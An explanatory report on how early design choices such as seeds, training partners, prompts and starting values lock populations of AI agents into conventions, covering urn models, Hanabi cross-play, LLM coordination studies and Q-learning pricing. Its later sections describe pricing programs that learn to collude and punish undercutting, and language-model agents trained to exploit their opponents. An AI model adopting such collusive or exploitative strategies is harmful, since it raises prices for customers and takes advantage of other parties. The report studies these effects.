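# How early design choices shape the long-run behaviour of interacting AI systems

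## What it means for a population of AI systems to depend on its start

An AI agent is a program that takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out with little or no human direction. Many agents run on a large language model, a system trained on text to continue text, which lets it read messages and write replies or commands. Agents also interact with each other. For example, one agent negotiates a purchase with another, several edit the same code, and rival sellers' pricing programs react to each other. Agents form a population when their outputs become inputs for one another, directly or through a shared record. The population can then behave in ways that nobody could predict from a single agent.

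An early design choice is a decision that someone makes before or at the start of the interaction, and it can concern any of four things. The first is training, meaning the data, the rewards and the partners an agent practised with. The second is the agent's setup, which includes its prompt (the written instructions it receives at the outset) and its memory. The third is the interaction rules, which determine who meets whom, in what order, and what each agent sees of the others. The fourth is the starting state, meaning whatever the agents already do, or the shared record already contains, when the first round begins. Some of these choices are much easier to undo than others. An operator can rewrite a prompt in a minute, but changing a model's training means training it again.

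Suppose twenty agents exchange dates and can use either of two workable formats, A or B. Each agent does better when it uses the same format as the others. Whichever format they settle on is a convention, meaning one of several workable options that agents follow because the others do. If all twenty are using B after a month, their operator would want to know whether B was inevitable or whether a different first hour would have led to A.

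### Five terms

Path dependence means that the later state of a population depends on the order of earlier events as well as on its present rules. Economists developed the idea for technologies and institutions, and they use the term in a wide and a narrow sense. Castaldi and Dosi, in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, use the wide sense, which covers any dependence of the present on earlier states. The economic historian Paul David, whom they quote, uses the narrow sense, which requires the process to be non-ergodic, meaning that its long-run odds never become independent of what happened along the way. Experiments with AI agents can establish path dependence in the wide sense, but because they run for a limited time, they can at best make it plausible in the narrow sense.

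A population is locked in when it stays in a state that it would not reach, or would leave, if it started over under the same rules. Some writers on AI risk use the term only for states that last centuries or longer, but in experiments a few hundred rounds can be enough. Sensitivity to starting conditions means that a small difference at the start grows into a large difference later. A basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead a population to the same long-run state. A metastable state lasts a very long time, though chance could eventually move the population out of it.

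Path dependence, lock-in and sensitivity to the start can each occur without the others. Suppose the twenty agents respond only to the last two messages in a shared channel, and their replies are quite random. The order of those two messages affects the next reply, which is path dependence, but some rounds later the messages no longer have any effect, so there is no lock-in. Now suppose the agents never err and always adopt the majority format, and an operator starts them all on B. They stay on B permanently, just as they would have stayed on A. This is lock-in without path dependence, because there is no sequence of chance events whose order could matter. This population is also not sensitive to its start in general, because it ends on B whether twelve or nineteen agents begin there. The basin of B contains every start with more than ten agents on B, and a single agent makes a difference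 only near the basin's edge.

Chaos theory studies systems that are sensitive to their start without being locked in. Castaldi and Dosi mention the logistic function, a simple rule with complicated results. One version takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Sequences starting at 0.400 and 0.401 reach about 0.30 and 1.00 after ten steps, and neither settles afterwards. If a single basin covers every start, the start makes no difference in the long run. Metastability can also occur without lock-in. If the rules lead every fresh population to B first, and rare mistakes carry it to A a billion rounds later, the long stay on B is metastable. It is not lock-in, because a fresh start would lead back to B.

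### The Pólya urn

The standard model of an early accident with lasting effects is an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. After a second red, the probability rises to 3/4. The first three draws are therefore all red in a quarter of such urns (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), which leaves four red balls and one blue.

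If the urn holds r red balls out of n, the next draw adds a red ball with probability r/n. The expected number of red balls is then r + r/n out of n + 1, so the expected share of red is still r/n. The share changes with every draw, but its expected value after the next draw always equals its current value, which makes it a martingale. *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) explains that such a share must also converge to a limit. After three reds, the expected long-run share is therefore the current share, 4/5.

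That figure is an average over the urn's many possible futures. After three reds, the long-run share of red follows a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1, so blue still has a one in sixteen chance of ending up in the majority. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) shows that when an urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The first few draws largely determine which share a given urn approaches, because the first draw shifts the share of red from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the thousandth can shift it by less than a thousandth.

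Without the extra ball, the effect disappears because each draw gives red with probability 1/2 regardless of earlier draws. If the first three draws are red, the expected share of red in the first 1,000 draws is then 0.5015, compared with about 0.8 when the extra ball is added. Timing matters in the urn for the same reason. Adding three red balls at the start raises the expected long-run share of red from 0.5 to 0.8, while adding them to an evenly split urn after 1,000 draws raises it only to about 0.501.

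The size of the starting stock is therefore a separate design choice. If an urn starts with R red and B blue balls and gains Δ balls per draw, the long-run share of red follows a beta distribution with parameters R/Δ and B/Δ. *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) gives this formula and describes the process as non-ergodic. An urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour and gains one per draw settles within about seven percentage points of an even split in 95 per cent of runs. For agents that copy from a shared record, the equivalent would be a record that already holds many entries, evenly split between the options, when the first agent arrives.

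Agents need not copy in proportion to what they find, and economists such as W. Brian Arthur generalised the urn to model competing technologies. If x is the present share of red and f(x) is the probability that the next ball is red, then the simple urn has f(x) = x everywhere, so the urn can settle at any share. If the next colour is instead the majority colour in a random sample of three, then f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which equals x only when x is 0, 1/2 or 1. The middle share is unstable because a lead for either colour tends to grow, so this modest change in how agents use what they see reduces a continuum of possible outcomes to two, all red or no red.

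### How much newcomers see of the past

In the urn model, agents copy in one particular way. In *Social Learning and the Shadow of the Past*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) ask what one can conclude without knowing how the agents decide. They model an infinite population in which a fixed share of agents leaves each round. Each newcomer observes zero or more actions by agents already there, then chooses an action and sticks to it. The number of actions observed can vary between newcomers. A decision rule gives the probability that a newcomer chooses each action after each possible set of observations.

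They find that a population of this kind allows some decision rule with at least two steady states if and only if the mean number of observed actions is greater than one, or every newcomer observes exactly one action. In all other cases, every decision rule has a single steady state, and the population converges to it from any start.

The second half follows from comparing two populations with the same rules but different present mixes of actions, separated by a distance d. Among the agents who stay, this distance is unchanged. Newcomers in the two populations can differ only because they observe different actions, so if they observe μ actions on average, the distance between their mixes is at most μ times d. If a share β of agents is replaced each round, the distance between the populations one round later is at most (1 − β + βμ) times d. When μ is below one, this factor is also below one,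 so the distance shrinks towards zero over repeated rounds.

Heller and Mohlin illustrate the boundary with two technologies. In both versions of the example, 99 per cent of newcomers see one agent and copy it. If the other 1 per cent see nobody and choose at random, newcomers see 0.99 agents on average, and the population converges to an even split from any starting point. If that 1 per cent instead see three agents and follow the majority, the average is 1.02, and whichever technology has the initial majority takes over completely. The difference emerges slowly. If a tenth of the population is replaced each round and 60 per cent start on the first technology, the example's rules imply that its share after a hundred rounds is about 59 per cent in the first version and 60.5 per cent in the second.

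A start has a lasting influence in any useful sense only if at least two steady states are locally stable, meaning that the population returns to them after a small disturbance. Heller and Mohlin prove that when the mean number of observations is above two, there is always some decision rule that produces at least two such states. When the mean is above one but no more than two, whether such a rule exists depends on how the observations are distributed. They give an example with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. Agents defect against an opponent they have mostly seen defecting, cooperate with one they have mostly seen cooperating, and defect with probability 51 per cent on a tie. With 1.95 observations on average, any initial amount of defection ends in universal defection. With 2.05, there are two basins, and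 everyone ends up cooperating if the initial rate of defection is below 31 per cent.

Below one observation, the effect of the start is guaranteed to fade under every decision rule, but above the thresholds the theorems show only that some rule makes the start last. A population whose agents ignore what they see will lose all trace of its start, however much they observe. Heller and Mohlin account for this with an effective number of observations, which discounts each observation by how strongly it can sway the choice. For example, if agents see one action, and then choose A with probability 0.9 after seeing A and 0.2 after seeing B, the effective number is 0.7, and the population ends with two thirds choosing A from every start.

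In an earlier version of the paper, Heller and Mohlin consider rock-paper-scissors players who each see exactly one past move and play whatever beats it. The initial shares of rock, paper and scissors then rotate among the three moves forever, so the start has a permanent influence even though the population never settles. If some players see nothing, that influence dies out.

A language-model agent that reads a shared channel will often see far more than two earlier actions. For such agents, the theorem does not guarantee that the effect of the start will fade. Whether it does depends on how they respond to what they read.

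### Rare mistakes and long waits

Chance averages out in an infinite population, but in a finite one a run of unlikely events can, given enough time, move the group from one stable state to another. In 1993 economists used this to develop a theory of which convention wins in the long run in coordination games, where each player wants to match the others, as in the date format example.

Suppose that a match on format A gives each agent 2 points, a match on B gives 1 and a mismatch gives none. Every round, each of the twenty agents picks the format that would have scored higher against the previous round's shares, but with probability 1/100 it picks the other one by mistake. Format A is the better choice when more than a third of the agents use it. If all the agents start on B, seven must pick A by mistake in the same round for the group to switch. The probability of that is about seven in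 ten billion, so the average wait is about 1.4 billion rounds. Switching back to B takes fourteen simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait is roughly 200 trillion times longer. Over a long enough period, the group therefore spends almost all its time on A, whichever format it started on.

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved that when mistakes are very rare, one convention typically prevails almost all of the time in the long run. He called this convention stochastically stable. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, found that ongoing random changes drastically reduce the set of long-run outcomes. In games with two options, the prevailing convention is the risk-dominant one, meaning the better reply for a player who expects half of the others to choose each option. It does not always give the highest payoff when everybody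 adopts it. These populations are not path dependent in David's narrow sense, because the odds of each outcome in the very long run are the same from every start.

With forty agents instead of twenty, the move from B to A needs fourteen simultaneous mistakes and takes on average nearly 400 million times as long. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that in large populations where anyone can meet anyone, history largely determines what people play over any realistic horizon. Arieli and Young later showed in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* that the time to approach equilibrium can grow exponentially with population size even when the payoffs are very simple. The inferior convention is then metastable, so it looks permanent to an observer who can watch for only a limited time.

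The wait for a population to switch conventions can be much shorter when agents respond only to a few neighbours or when they make errors often enough. In Ellison's model, where agents sit on a ring, a small cluster can switch by accident and then hold its new convention against the agents around it. Clusters form in many places at once, so the expected wait has an upper limit that does not rise with the size of the population. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, studied fully mixed populations whose members make a mistake less often the more payoff it would lose them. They found that the wait grows exponentially with the number of agents when noise is below a critical level, but stays bounded when noise is above it. With an initial error rate of about 5 per cent, most of the population adopts the better option after roughly 20 to 50 revisions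 per agent. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) extended such a bound to networks of any shape.

The transition in the same coordination problem can be fast or practically endless, depending on settings that a designer of AI agents partly controls. An operator chooses the contact network and can adjust how randomly a language model picks its words. Only experiments can settle whether that randomness acts like the mistakes in these models of coordination.

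### Why one run proves nothing

Castaldi and Dosi point out that social scientists usually observe only one of the many histories that the same initial conditions would have allowed. This is a severe problem for anyone studying the urn because, given its long-run share, its draws behave exactly like independent draws with that probability, a classical result that *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) restates. No statistical test can therefore distinguish the record of a single urn that settles at 0.8 from that of a coin with a fixed 80 per cent bias. Similarly, if a group of agents uses format B four times out of five, the cause may be a preference that training gave to every member or the group's first three messages.

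An advantage of software is that an experimenter can repeat a run under the same rules with fresh chance events. Each repeat is called a replicate. Twenty runs of the biased coin, with a thousand tosses each, all finish within a few hundredths of 0.8, whereas twenty fresh urns scatter over the whole range. Spread among replicates is therefore the evidence that early chance events matter. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten runs that all end on B are still compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a one-in-four chance that the next ends on A.

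Replicates that share a starting state may agree because of the rules or because of that shared start. An experimenter can tell which by changing the start and holding everything else fixed. If groups that begin with two, eight, twelve and eighteen agents on A all end on B, the rules favour B over that whole range. If the outcome flips between eight and twelve, the border between two basins lies in that range. The runs must also be long enough. With Heller and Mohlin's technologies, a hundred rounds would barely separate a population that is drifting back to an even split from one that is heading for a monopoly.

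A reversal test begins after the population has settled. The experimenter changes some condition until the group switches, for example by adding agents that insist on A, and then restores the condition step by step. If the group's state on the way back differs from its state on the way out under the same conditions, the group shows hysteresis, which experimenters can also measure in groups of language models. A group that fails to return within a thousand rounds may still be metastable; the twenty agents of the worked example would appear permanently stuck in any experiment of practical length. Waiting longer is only one way to probe such a state. Castaldi and Dosi list several other forces that have broken lock-in in economic history, including invasion by practices from elsewhere, diversity among the agents and radically new technology, so a group that withstands random mistakes may still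 switch under one of these.

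## Agents trained together that cannot work with agents from another training run

Training can fix an agent's conventions before it encounters any agent from another training run. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. In self-play, it practises with copies of itself. Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the agent's initial behaviour and the chance events during training. Runs of the same code with different seeds are called replicates. Researchers can compare the finished agents side by side or have agents from different runs play together, which is called cross-play. Agents that score much lower in cross-play than in self-play depend on conventions specific to their own run.

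Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy from any equilibrium guarantees the same minimum result against every opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold in games with a shared reward, because a strategy that works perfectly with one partner can be useless with another.

### How a random preference becomes a convention

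Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they receive its reward, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

Suppose the random start gives an agent a 12 per cent chance of pulling lever 4, which is worth 1 point, and just under a 10 per cent chance of pulling each of the others. When the agent plays with its copy, lever 4 scores 0.12 points on average, any other 1-point lever about 0.098, and the 0.9-point lever about 0.088. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to pull lever 4. The copy changes in the same way, which raises lever 4's average score further, until both players always pull it and score a full point. The agent then has no reason to switch, because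 any other lever would score nothing with this partner. A different random seed would probably have led to a different lever.

Two agents from separate runs settle on the same 1-point lever only one time in nine, so they average about 0.11 points together. Their designers could not have predicted this from the training scores, which were perfect in both runs. If both agents had learned to pull the tenth lever, they would have earned 0.9 points every time. Agents trained through self-play to maximise the team's score never settle on that lever, because a pair that trains together can earn 1 point by agreeing on one of the others.

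### Hanabi scores within and between runs

Hu and colleagues then studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players build a stack in each of five colours by adding cards in order from 1 to 5. Each correct card scores a point, for a maximum of 25, and three misplayed cards end the game. Players can give a limited number of hints, and each hint identifies all of the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Because hints are scarce, players benefit from giving them extra meanings, such as "play your oldest card".

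The researchers tested an existing self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder, on its own and with two additions, used separately and together. The first addition, which they named Other-Play, randomly relabels the colours for each player during training. The second trains the agent to also predict whether its cards are playable. For each of the four methods, they trained twelve agents, using four network designs and three seeds per design. Every pair of agents trained with the same method then played 10,000 games.

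| Training method | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run | Another run, worst agent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Self-play with relabelling | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. In cross-play, agents trained with ordinary self-play lose almost nine tenths of their score, and relabelling recovers more than half of that loss. The prediction task alone helps slightly more than relabelling, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. An early choice unrelated to symmetry can therefore make agents more compatible too.

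The scores are low because the agents attach different meanings to the same hint. In one pair of self-play agents, the first hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. Agents trained with relabelling used colour hints mostly to mark cards worth saving or to clarify a later hint about rank, and people can follow these uses more easily.

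Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. Yet the same self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. An agent that plays well with agents from other runs of the same training method may therefore still play poorly with people.

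### Why relabelling removes arbitrary conventions

A relabelling, or symmetry, renames parts of a game without changing its rules or rewards. In the lever game, any reordering of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but the 0.9 lever has to stay where it is. In Hanabi, there are 120 ways to rename the five colours. At the start of each training game, Other-Play gives each player a relabelling chosen at random and independently of the other player's. An agent that always pulls "lever 4" then plays with a copy of itself whose lever 4 is usually a different physical lever. They pull the same lever one time in nine, so the agent earns 0.11 points on average. Every relabelling leaves the 0.9 lever in place, so choosing it still earns 0.9. Reinforcement learning therefore leads the agent to choose the 0.9 lever in every run.

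Self-play looks for the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest score J(π, π) when it plays with a copy of itself. Other-Play instead maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ of the game, where φ(π) is the same policy after relabelling. Relabelling everything in the same way for both players leaves the score unchanged, so applying a further random relabelling to both does not affect the average. The first player then has one random relabelling and the second has two in succession, which together amount to a random relabelling independent of the first player's. The training score therefore equals the average score of two agents that made their arbitrary choices independently, as separately trained agents do.

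Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer adopts Other-Play, the partner's designer cannot do better than by adopting it too, and that no other stable pair of learning methods gives a higher reward. The proof assumes that the agents start with no shared names for levers, colours or actions.

### Where relabelling fails

Other-Play works only if someone supplies the environment's symmetries. This is easy for the colours of playing cards, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that discovering an environment's symmetries is computationally hard. They instead use levels of reasoning, training each level to play well with the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without obtaining high cross-play scores. Cui and colleagues trained all levels at the same time and achieved results competitive with other methods, so the training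 schedule alone can determine whether an approach works.

Some private conventions also survive relabelling. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Renaming the colours does not change this rule, because the rule treats all colours alike. Such conventions appeared more often in larger networks. Agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other runs, but cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complex.

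A third difficulty is that a game can have several equally good solutions that relabelling cannot turn into one another. Suppose there is an eleventh lever that also earns the players 0.9 points when both pull it, but they lose 0.1 points when only one does. Relabelling never swaps the two 0.9 levers because their rules differ. Agents can earn 0.9 points in training by both always pulling the same one of these levers, and separate runs can settle on different levers.

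Independent developers will also write different code for the same method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by training agents with 22 versions of Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game. The versions differed in details such as network type, learning rate schedule and initial weights, and each had eight seeds. The researchers discarded eleven versions that performed too poorly in self-play. Agents from the rest scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. The retained versions all scored at least 5 in self-play, so agents still did slightly worse with partners from other runs, but differences in code did not add to this loss. The result covers one game and one underlying learning algorithm. It is still unclear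 whether it holds for others, such as Q-learning, which also features in research on pricing software.

### Varied training partners

A designer who does not know a game's symmetries can instead train an agent with many different partners. In fictitious co-play, the designer first runs self-play with several seeds and saves copies of each agent at different stages, from beginner to expert. A new agent then learns to play well with all of these copies. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) formulates the aim as an agent that scores as high as possible with partners it has never seen.

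This does not help in the lever game. If the experts in the collection are spread evenly over the nine 1-point levers, pulling any one of those levers earns 0.11 points on average, and pulling the 0.9 lever earns nothing. Adding beginners who choose at random makes little difference, since with them a 1-point lever earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever only 0.09. The best response to the collection is still an arbitrary 1-point lever. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents in Hanabi and found that this did not produce high cross-play scores. They noted afterwards that the method was bound to fail in the lever game.

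Training with varied partners is more useful when an agent has time to observe and adapt. If the lever game lasts many rounds, an agent that has met partners with different habits can learn to watch which lever its partner pulls and then follow. But Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, conclude that training with more diverse partners often fails to make agents reliable with unfamiliar ones. They instead create virtual versions of a game in which some states are blocked, which exposes the agent to a wide range of partners who play imperfectly. They report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks, including with human partners.

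### Learning rules that account for the other learner

Unlike the players in the games so far, those in the Prisoner's Dilemma don't want the same thing. Two agents that each treat the other's behaviour as fixed will both learn to defect. Playing the game repeatedly could make cooperation worthwhile, because each player can reward or punish the other, but an agent can discover this only if its learning accounts for how the other will respond.

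Opponent shaping makes an agent account for how other agents learn. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which adjusts an agent's policy according to how the change would affect the other agent's next learning step. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, a strategy that repeats the partner's previous move. LOLA requires knowledge of the other agent's learning rule and looks only one learning step ahead. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, introduced in 2022, removed both restrictions by letting the shaping agent observe many of the other agent's updates before making its own.

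*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the idea to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Two copies played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in episodes of 20 rounds. In the baseline, both copies updated after every episode, and both came to defect, earning 1 point each per round. In the shaping condition, one copy, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and had a running count of past outcomes in its prompt, while its opponent still updated after every episode. The shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its opponent 0.10. The shaper first cooperated often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly reduced its own cooperation. Giving an ordinary learner a record of past play did not have this effect, so the advantage came from the learning schedule.

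The opponent's starting behaviour hardly affected the shaper's final score, which was between 3.95 and 3.99 points per round whether the opponent began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each baseline run settled into a pattern where one agent swerved and the other drove straight on, with chance deciding which did which. With a shaper, the opponent swerved in practically every round.

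Shaping can also leave both agents better off. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Nine out of ten baseline runs ended with both agents hunting hares, while runs with a shaper consistently ended with both hunting the stag. When the researchers changed the shaper's reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma to make mutual cooperation its best outcome, every run ended in cooperation. The experiments used a single small model that could choose only between two fixed moves, so they do not show how well shaping works between larger models that can talk.

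In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found the same drift towards defection in several larger open models, although language models often start with a tendency to cooperate, acquired from human text and later training. They used standard reinforcement learning to train pairs of models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items. They also removed the dilemma's name and called its moves A and B so that the models would not recognise it. In all three games, average rewards fell to the level of greedy play. The resulting agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that had not undergone this training.

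The proposed remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes the weight that training gives to each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. Standard training weights an action by the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses A₁ + c × A₂ × S, where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, S is a running total of the agent's own earlier advantages that counts recent ones more heavily, and c is a positive constant. For example, if c is 0.5 and an action makes no difference to the agent (A₁ = 0) but benefits the other (A₂ = 2), the weight equals S. Training therefore encourages the action if the agent has recently done well and S is 1, but discourages it if the agent has done badly and S is −1. The agent learns to return favours and to punish exploitation.

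Agents trained this way cooperated with each other, and a greedy agent trained against a fixed copy of one could not exploit it. Piche and colleagues also trained agents against earlier versions of themselves, because self-play can produce agents that do well only against recent versions. The method requires the other agent's advantage estimates during training, so separate companies would have to agree to share them.

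Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) avoid this requirement in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* by using varied partners. Their agents learn to adapt to each partner within a single game, without further training. This adaptability makes them exploitable, and when two such agents try to steer each other, the mutual pressure leads them to cooperate.

### Language models from different developers

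Language models can fail in cross-play even without joint training. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them in several small games, including Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, but the two have not agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees a total of 5. If she signals to a partner whose convention is unknown and Bob always guesses, he is right half the time and the pair averages zero.

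In one part of the study, five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each wrote six programs that could play both roles. A program playing with itself averaged 9.75 points. Pairs of different programs by the same model averaged 2.41, and pairs by different models averaged −0.51. Gemini's programs were always compatible with each other and scored 10, but with other models' programs they averaged −1.63. Claude's programs scored −7.50 with one another, though this figure comes from only three pairs. The choice of model can therefore supply a convention, as a seed does in self-play, but some models write programs that do not share one.

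The models' written reasoning helps explain the failures. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that the meaning of the light was arbitrary but still used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 considered "on" the natural signal for dog. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it then removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. Otherwise it switched the light on for either animal, so Bob learned nothing from it.

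More capable models and longer reasoning do not reliably solve the problem. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86 when they raised its reasoning effort from low to high. With Claude Opus 5, Alice never removed the wall at low effort but did so in 74 per cent of games at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 11 per cent of games even at high effort. In full Hanabi, the best specialised methods now score above 24 with unfamiliar partners, while the strongest language models in a 2026 benchmark averaged about 15, even with programmed help.

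Language models share the meanings of words, an advantage that Other-Play rules out. In a small card game with two equally good conventions and a safe option worth 8 points, programs written by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, because most matched the cards and actions in alphabetical and numerical order. This agreement is fragile because alphabetical order can change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German, so agents that read the same game in different languages could choose opposite conventions.

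Hayler and colleagues therefore propose that developers give all their agents the same short set of principles. Under these principles, agents should avoid any signal or division of roles that they could replace with an equivalent one. This is close to a verbal version of Other-Play's relabelling. They tested the principles in Cat & Dog with all sixteen pairings of four models. Without the principles, each pairing's average score over five games ranged from −1 to 7, while with them every pairing scored 5 in every game. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games was much less reliable.

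The principles also make agents too cautious when they have time to form a convention during play. In a ten-round game similar to Cat & Dog, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the principles in their prompts, both scored 50 because they chose the safe option in every round. In another game, two players had to cross a fragile bridge one at a time. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14 per cent of games without the principles and in 30 per cent with them, as each player waited for the other to go first.

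## Pricing algorithms whose learning rule decides the price

When two sellers' programs coordinate on a high price, both sellers earn more and their customers pay more. Hotels and airlines have used pricing software for decades, and it is now common in online marketplaces too. Newer programs can learn a pricing strategy by trial and error. If they keep prices above the competitive level without being instructed to, economists call this algorithmic collusion. Some use the term for any high price that results, while others reserve it for high prices that the programs maintain by punishing a seller who undercuts. Competition law is hard to apply in either case because it typically targets explicit agreements between firms.

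The competitive price in these studies is the one at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price gives the sellers the highest combined profit.

### A running value for each price

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a running value for each price, which estimates the total profit that will follow from charging it now. If the program remembers earlier prices, it keeps a separate set of values for each remembered situation, or state. Suppose it charges price a in state s, earns profit π and arrives in state s′. It then replaces the old value Q(s, a) with

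(1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the value moves towards the new evidence. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value of any price in the new state, and the discount factor δ determines how much next period's profit counts today. For example, suppose the old value is 6, the profit is 0.3 and the highest value in the new state is 6.2, with α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95. The new evidence is 0.3 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 6.19, so the value rises from 6 to about 6.03. All other values stay the same.

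The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes explores by picking a price at random. Without exploration, it might never try a price that starts with a low value. A program that learns alone in a stable environment will find the best strategy if it tries everything often enough. That guarantee fails when two programs learn at once, as they do in self-play, because each one keeps changing the other's environment.

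### High prices in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs set prices for similar but not identical products. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so it had 225 states and 3,375 values to learn. The programs chose entirely at random at first, and the share of random choices then declined towards zero. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and ended a session once neither program's highest-valued price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods.

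Nearly all sessions settled, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods. Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain, which is the sellers' extra profit over competition divided by the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. It is 0 under competition and 100 per cent under perfect collusion. The gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across the settings. It averaged 85 per cent in the setting they examined most closely, so each seller earned about 44 per cent more there than under competition. The gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

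Sessions with identical settings ended with different prices. The two programs charged the same constant price in just over a quarter of them. In the others, they charged different prices from each other, repeated a cycle of prices, or both. The rules made high prices very likely, but chance during learning determined which high prices a pair settled on.

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program lowered its own price in the next period, and both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. For instance, the rival cut its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish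 undercutting and then resume cooperation.

Two further tests supported this view. Programs without memory, which could not react to a rival's price cut, earned little more than the competitive profit. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future punishment hardly counted, the profit gain dropped to 16 per cent.

### Starting values and two ways of updating them

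High prices can also persist between programs that cannot punish. Suppose two sellers compete for one sale per round, have no costs and can charge either 10 or 6. The customer buys from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the revenue if their prices are equal. Each earns 5 if both charge 10, and 3 if both charge 6. If only one charges 6, it earns 6 and the other earns nothing. The programs have no memory, never explore and give no weight to the future, so each keeps only two values, one for each price. With a learning rate of 0.1, a new value is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the profit.

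In the first version, each program updates only its value for the price it has just charged, so the starting values alone can decide the price. If both programs start with a value of 7 for the high price of 10 and 3 for the low price of 6, both charge 10 and earn 5. The value of the high price falls to 6.8, then to 6.62, and continues towards 5. It never drops below 3, so neither program ever charges 6 or learns that undercutting would earn more. If both start with 2 for the high price and 4 for the low one, they charge 6 and earn 3. The value of the low price falls towards 3 but stays above 2, so they charge 6 permanently.

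In the second version, each program receives its rival's price and the customer's choice rule, and updates both values with what each price would have earned. While the rival charges 10, the high price earns 5 and the low price would earn 6. Starting from 7 and 3, the two values move towards 5 and 6, and the low price's value overtakes the high price's after 16 rounds. Both programs then switch to 6. Against a rival charging 6, the low price earns 3 and the high price would earn nothing, so neither program switches back. Programs that start with values of 2 and 4 charge 6 from the beginning and continue to do so.

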